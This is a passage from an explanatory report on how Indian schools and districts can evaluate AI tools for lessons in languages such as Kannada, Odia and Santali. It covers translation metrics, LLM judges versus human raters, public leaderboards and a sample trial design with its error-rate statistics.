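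The two sides also overlap, because some Indian models are adapted from foreign ones. Bodhan AI built its translator from Google's Gemma 4, its text recogniser partly from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and its speech recogniser from NVIDIA's Canary. Improvements in general models give Indian developers a better starting point, as long as foreign companies keep releasing models that others can adapt. A state could therefore use an Indian model for speech and a general one for writing lessons.

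The main uncertainty is whether general models will come to work well in the smallest languages. Companies have good commercial reasons to improve their models' Hindi, but much weaker ones to teach a model to read Santali's script. Gemini's result in Santali suggests that a model can be excellent in large languages and still useless in a small one.

### Native writing and shared corrections

Teachers can also write lessons in their own language from the start. They can choose examples that children know, explain ideas in an order that suits the language, and use words that a nine-year-old understands. These lessons would also be valuable training data. If Santali-speaking teachers wrote 965 lessons of 900 words each, matching the number of English plans used in the Karnataka trial, they would produce about 870,000 words, more than all the Santali in FineWeb2.

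Producing good lessons mostly takes people's time. If a good lesson takes four hours to write, a set of 965 would take 3,860 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person. Correcting machine-made drafts at an hour each would take about 24 weeks. At the speed Bodhan AI reports for a single data-centre processor, its model could translate the whole set in about a quarter of an hour, so better translation software saves time mainly by leaving reviewers less to correct.

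Sharing corrections, as the Karnataka researchers suggested, would spread this work. Once a reviewer had approved a correction, the right term could also go into the glossary, and the old and new sentences could become training examples.

Collecting the corrections would probably be hard, because teachers in the Karnataka trial edited only about 19 of their Kannada plans on the platform. A button for marking a wrong word might get more corrections than a full editing screen, but nobody seems to have tested this. Paying teachers or giving them time off from other duties would probably help too.

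A shared system would also spread bad corrections. A teacher in northern Karnataka may replace a word that is normal in the south, and someone then has to decide whether to keep one version or both. Reviewers need to know the subject as well as the language. Kannada has many teachers who could do this, but Santali and Bodo have far fewer, and those few may already be the ones every textbook and translation project asks for help.

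## How can a school find out whether a tool works in its language?

The most dependable method is to have teachers who know the language and the subject mark a sample of the tool's responses to requests from their own classrooms. A district could do this with 60 requests and a few days of two teachers' time. Automatic scores and public rankings take less work to use, but they are weak evidence about lessons, and few cover the smallest languages.

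### Why lists and averages are not enough

A maker's list of supported languages doesn't show whether a tool can explain fractions to a Class 4 pupil in Odia. An average score across languages isn't much more useful, because it can hide poor results in one of them. A model that scores 90% in nine languages and 30% in Santali averages 84%.

Averages across tasks have the same fault. In Telugu, GPT-4o was good at identifying pupils' misconceptions but poor at tutoring. A school therefore has to test a tool on its own combination of language, grade, subject and task. Good Class 8 science worksheets in Kannada are weak evidence that the tool will write good Class 3 stories in the same language.

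Public testing is expanding, but it does not yet cover teaching. Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) describes a platform that AI4Bharat and Josh Talks launched in August. The areas it lists include speech, documents, safety and legal reasoning, but not teaching.

### Automatic translation scores

If a tool translates lessons, software can score the translations. BLEU, an older method, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. It works poorly for Kannada because a correct word with a different ending counts as a miss.

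Newer metrics are trained on human ratings of translations. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (Ahsan, Mujadia and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called COMTAIL, trained on about a million ratings collected from 275 people. It covers 13 Indian languages, including Odia and Dogri but not Santali or Bodo.

Kendall's tau measures how closely a metric's ranking of translations matches that of human raters. It is 1 if they always put two translations in the same order and 0 if they do so half the time. BLEU scored 0.29, the widely used metric COMET 0.44 and COMTAIL 0.53. Ignoring ties, these metrics agreed with the raters on about 65%, 72% and 77% of pairs, respectively. A version of COMTAIL that doesn't need a human translation for comparison scored 0.54. This version is convenient for schools because they won't have a human translation of a new lesson.

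For translations from English, this version scored 0.60 in Kannada, 0.47 in Odia and 0.38 in Gujarati. A bigger problem for schools is that COMTAIL can pick out a bad translation but is a poor guide to which of two decent tools is better. Its tau fell to about 0.28 when all the translations came from good sources.

The subject of the training text also matters. A version trained only on government text scored 0.47 on health text, while one trained on health text scored 0.52. Neither was trained on school lessons. A district could use such a metric to decide which translations a teacher should check first, but the metric can't detect factual errors that were already in the English.

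### LLM judges

An LLM judge can mark a thousand lessons overnight, but its marks often differ from those of people who speak the language. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The answers and ratings came from *Pariksha* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project that gathered 90,000 human evaluations.

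The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| What they rated | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Invented content | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Whether the answer met checkable requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

The AI judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, so agreement among a company's judges doesn't show that they are right. Averaging several judges' ratings did not solve the problem, because it mostly strengthened the opinions they shared. The judges' ratings were much closer to people's when the requirements were checkable. The human raters didn't agree strongly with one another either, which is a good reason to use more than one teacher.

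A test in Bashkir, a low-resource language of Russia, gave similar results. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) reports correlations between judges and native speakers of 0.46 for grammar and 0.33 for coherence. The correlation for correct use of Bashkir was 0.16, too low to distinguish from chance.

A school can't correct an LLM judge's scores by adding or subtracting a few marks, because these judges can score too low or too high. Belay and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 generally gave language tutoring in ten African languages lower marks than native speakers did. But *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of LLM judges, cites research in which GPT-4 tended to score too high when people disagreed, especially in languages with fewer resources or non-Latin scripts. The survey also found that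 eight of the 33 papers it examined had not checked their judges against people or known answers, including one that relied on GPT-4o alone to judge Nepali.

Judges can also change their verdict when the same material appears in another language. Researchers measure agreement between languages with kappa, which is 1 when the verdicts always match and 0 when they match no more often than expected by chance. GPT-4o's best result in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) was 0.54. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), a base judge scored between 0.20 and 0.55 on six sets of questions.

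*M-GATE* (2026) reports a better result, a correlation of 0.78 between the average marks of three judges and those of three people. Agreement was no weaker in low-resource languages. However, the judges read only an English text that had been translated into the other language and back. This can reveal lost meaning but can also hide clumsy Kannada, because the translation back into English may smooth it out.

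Narrow questions are easier as well. In *Script Gap*, a judge decided whether a model had understood health messages written in Roman letters. It agreed with a person on 19 of 20 Hindi messages and 15 of 20 Nepali ones.

### Public voting

Users of Indic LLM-Arena type a request, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Khan (2025), in *Indic LLM-Arena*, explains that AI4Bharat will rank the models with the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each model a strength that predicts how often it would beat each of the others. AI4Bharat planned to publish the ranking once it had enough votes, but doesn't seem to have done so yet. The early selection of models was also narrow. Sankrityayan (2025), in *We Judged AI Models for Indian Experiences with the all-new Indic LLM-Arena*, found 19 models, which did not include Claude, DeepSeek or Sarvam 1.

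Even a ranking based on many votes may not help a school choose a tool. The general Text Arena had 9.2 million votes on 22 November 2026, when Arena (2026) listed the top model at 1,527 points and the tenth at 1,501. On the usual scale for such ratings, voters would prefer the top model to the tenth only about 54% of the time. They are also judging everyday chat, and a voter who doesn't know the right answer may well prefer a confident wrong one.

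Indic LLM-Arena is still useful as a free blind trial, since a teacher can type in a real request and compare two replies. Teachers should leave out pupils' details, because AI4Bharat plans to release the data in anonymised form.

### Samiksha

Samiksha is the largest attempt so far to have Indian-language speakers decide what to test. Karya, a company that pays rural and low-income Indians for data work, built it with the Collective Intelligence Project and Microsoft Research India. *Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues) describes interviews with 14 civil society organisations, half of which already ran chatbots. The interviews produced lists of topics in health, law, finance and education. Paid native speakers then wrote 23,785 questions from their own lives, in ten Indian languages and Indian English.

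The checkers rejected questions that sounded like a textbook or exam, so the education section is mostly about topics such as careers, college funding and choosing a school. It can't show whether a model teaches fractions well. Odia, Santali and Bodo are not included.

Speakers marked each answer for content, language, trustworthiness and local relevance. In a pilot, they had found it hard to judge whether answers were factually correct, so the researchers instead asked whether they would trust each answer. A school needs someone who knows the subject to check the facts.

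The choice of model mattered far more in some languages than in others. On a scale of 1 to 3, the best and worst models scored 0.17 points apart in Kannada but 0.73 apart in Assamese. When speakers compared two answers, they called both bad 23.8% of the time overall and 39.3% of the time in Tamil. A grammar check would miss some faults. For example, a Bengali speaker who asked about paying an electricity bill got advice about payment services in Bangladesh.

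GPT-5 had the strangest results. Four LLM judges ranked it first of 17 models, while people who scored answers one at a time ranked it last of 14. Across all the models, the two rankings agreed only weakly (Kendall's tau 0.27). But when people chose between two answers, GPT-5 came second. The way people gave their opinion evidently mattered too, although Bhat and colleagues treat the results mainly as a disagreement between people and LLM judges. The content and language scores were based on how many faults an answer had, not how serious they were, so a long answer could lose as much for its length as another did for leaving out something essential. A school should record how serious each fault is.

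After the researchers showed one judge, the Indian model Sarvam-M, examples of speakers' ratings, its agreement with people on the ranking rose by 80%. A district that has collected teachers' marks could try the same with them.

### A trial that a district could run

Suppose a district in Odisha wants to compare two tools for mathematics and environmental studies in Classes 3 to 5. It asks teachers to write down what they would request over the next two weeks, then picks 60 of these requests at random. The sample should cover different topics and include hurried or misspelled requests. An organiser gives each request to both tools once and keeps the first reply, even if it is poor.

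The organiser then puts all 120 replies into the same plain format, removes anything that identifies the tool, and shuffles them. The organiser also mixes in ten pieces written by local teachers, to show what marks ordinary material gets, and ten more containing deliberate errors, to test the markers. Ahsan and colleagues used similar checks and discarded 14.6% of their ratings because the raters had not reliably told good translations from bad ones.

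Two teachers who know Odia and the subjects mark everything independently. They give four separate marks because fluent language can make a reader less likely to question the facts.

| Mark | Question | Example of a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Is this correct, natural Odia? | A sentence that means the opposite of what it should |
| Facts | Is every statement and answer right? | A wrong answer in the answer key |
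| Curriculum fit | Does it use the syllabus's methods and terms? | A term that the textbook uses for something else |
| Level | Could a child in this class follow it? | An exercise that needs a skill from two years later |

Each teacher will need about 23 hours for the 140 pieces, at ten minutes each. The teachers should also note how long each reply would take to correct.

Next, the district compares the two teachers' marks. Suppose the first teacher fails 14 of one tool's 60 replies on language, the second fails 10, and they agree on 48. That is 80% agreement, but two teachers who failed replies at random at those rates would agree on 68%. Kappa is (80 − 68) / (100 − 68), or about 0.38, which is fairly weak. The teachers should discuss the replies they disagreed on and settle on a standard before anyone uses the totals. The curators in Karnataka also differed widely in how much they edited.

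The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many errors both teachers missed. If the first finds eight serious errors, the second finds six, and four are the same, they have found ten between them. The second teacher caught half of the first one's errors, so those six may be half of the total. That would make 12 errors, two of which both teachers missed. The real number is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one teacher to notice is usually hard for the other.

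A school may find it hard to tell which of the two tools is more reliable. Suppose the first tool alone makes a serious error on nine requests, and the second alone does on two. If the tools were equally reliable, a split at least that uneven would still happen by chance about one time in 15.

### How many replies are enough

If a tool makes a serious error in a share *p* of its replies, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent replies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 5%, the chance of 60 clean replies, meaning replies without a serious error, is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So 60 clean replies are good evidence that the rate is below about 5%, but not that it is much lower. To bring the limit down to 1%, the district needs about 300 clean replies, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean replies gives the approximate limit.

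The table shows the highest error rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence.

| Replies checked | No serious errors | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% | 34% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

A teacher who makes 200 plans a year would have ten with a serious error at an error rate of 5%, and two at 1%.

These limits assume that the teachers catch every error and that the replies are independent. If the teachers caught only eight of the ten planted errors, the 5% limit rises to about 6%. Errors also tend to repeat within a worksheet, so 60 questions from six worksheets amount to fewer than 60 separate tests. In the worst case they count as six, and six error-free worksheets are compatible with an error rate of up to 39%.

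Checking 300 full lessons is too much for most districts, but five districts could check 60 each and combine the results if they use the same tool, version and language. They should also look at each district's results separately, in case the tool does worse with one region's dialect. Short quiz questions are quicker to check, and a teacher who spends two minutes on each could check 300 in ten hours.

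### After a model update

A company can change the model behind a tool without changing the tool's name, and newer versions are sometimes worse in a particular language. Marks for the old version are therefore only weak evidence about the new one. The district should record the version and date of every trial and ask the company to announce changes in advance.

A school can quickly check a new version of a tool by rerunning 20 of the original requests and having a teacher mark the old and new replies together, without knowing which is which. If the new version makes serious errors in 10% of replies, there is an 88% chance that at least one will appear among the 20. At 5%, the chance is only 64%, so finding no serious errors is enough to continue cautious use but doesn't replace a full trial. Some requests should be new each time, in case the company has seen the old ones and tuned the tool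 to them.

### If the tool fails for pupils

A tool that isn't good enough for pupils may still help a bilingual teacher, depending on which of the four marks it fails. If it fails only on language, the teacher can ask for a plan in English or Hindi and teach from it in Odia, as many Kannada-medium teachers did with English plans in Karnataka. The teacher can also use it for activity ideas and practice sums, as long as they check the answers. If it fails on level, its explanations may still help the teacher prepare. If it fails on curriculum fit, the teacher can supply the textbook chapter and test it again.

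Failing on facts is more serious, because a teacher who has to verify every statement may save no time. The trial's correction times would show whether any time is saved. Until the tool passes on all four marks, pupils shouldn't use it alone, and teachers should read every worksheet it produces before handing it out. The school should also run a separate trial on pupils' own work before using the tool for marking, because a model that writes acceptable Odia may still misread a child's writing.
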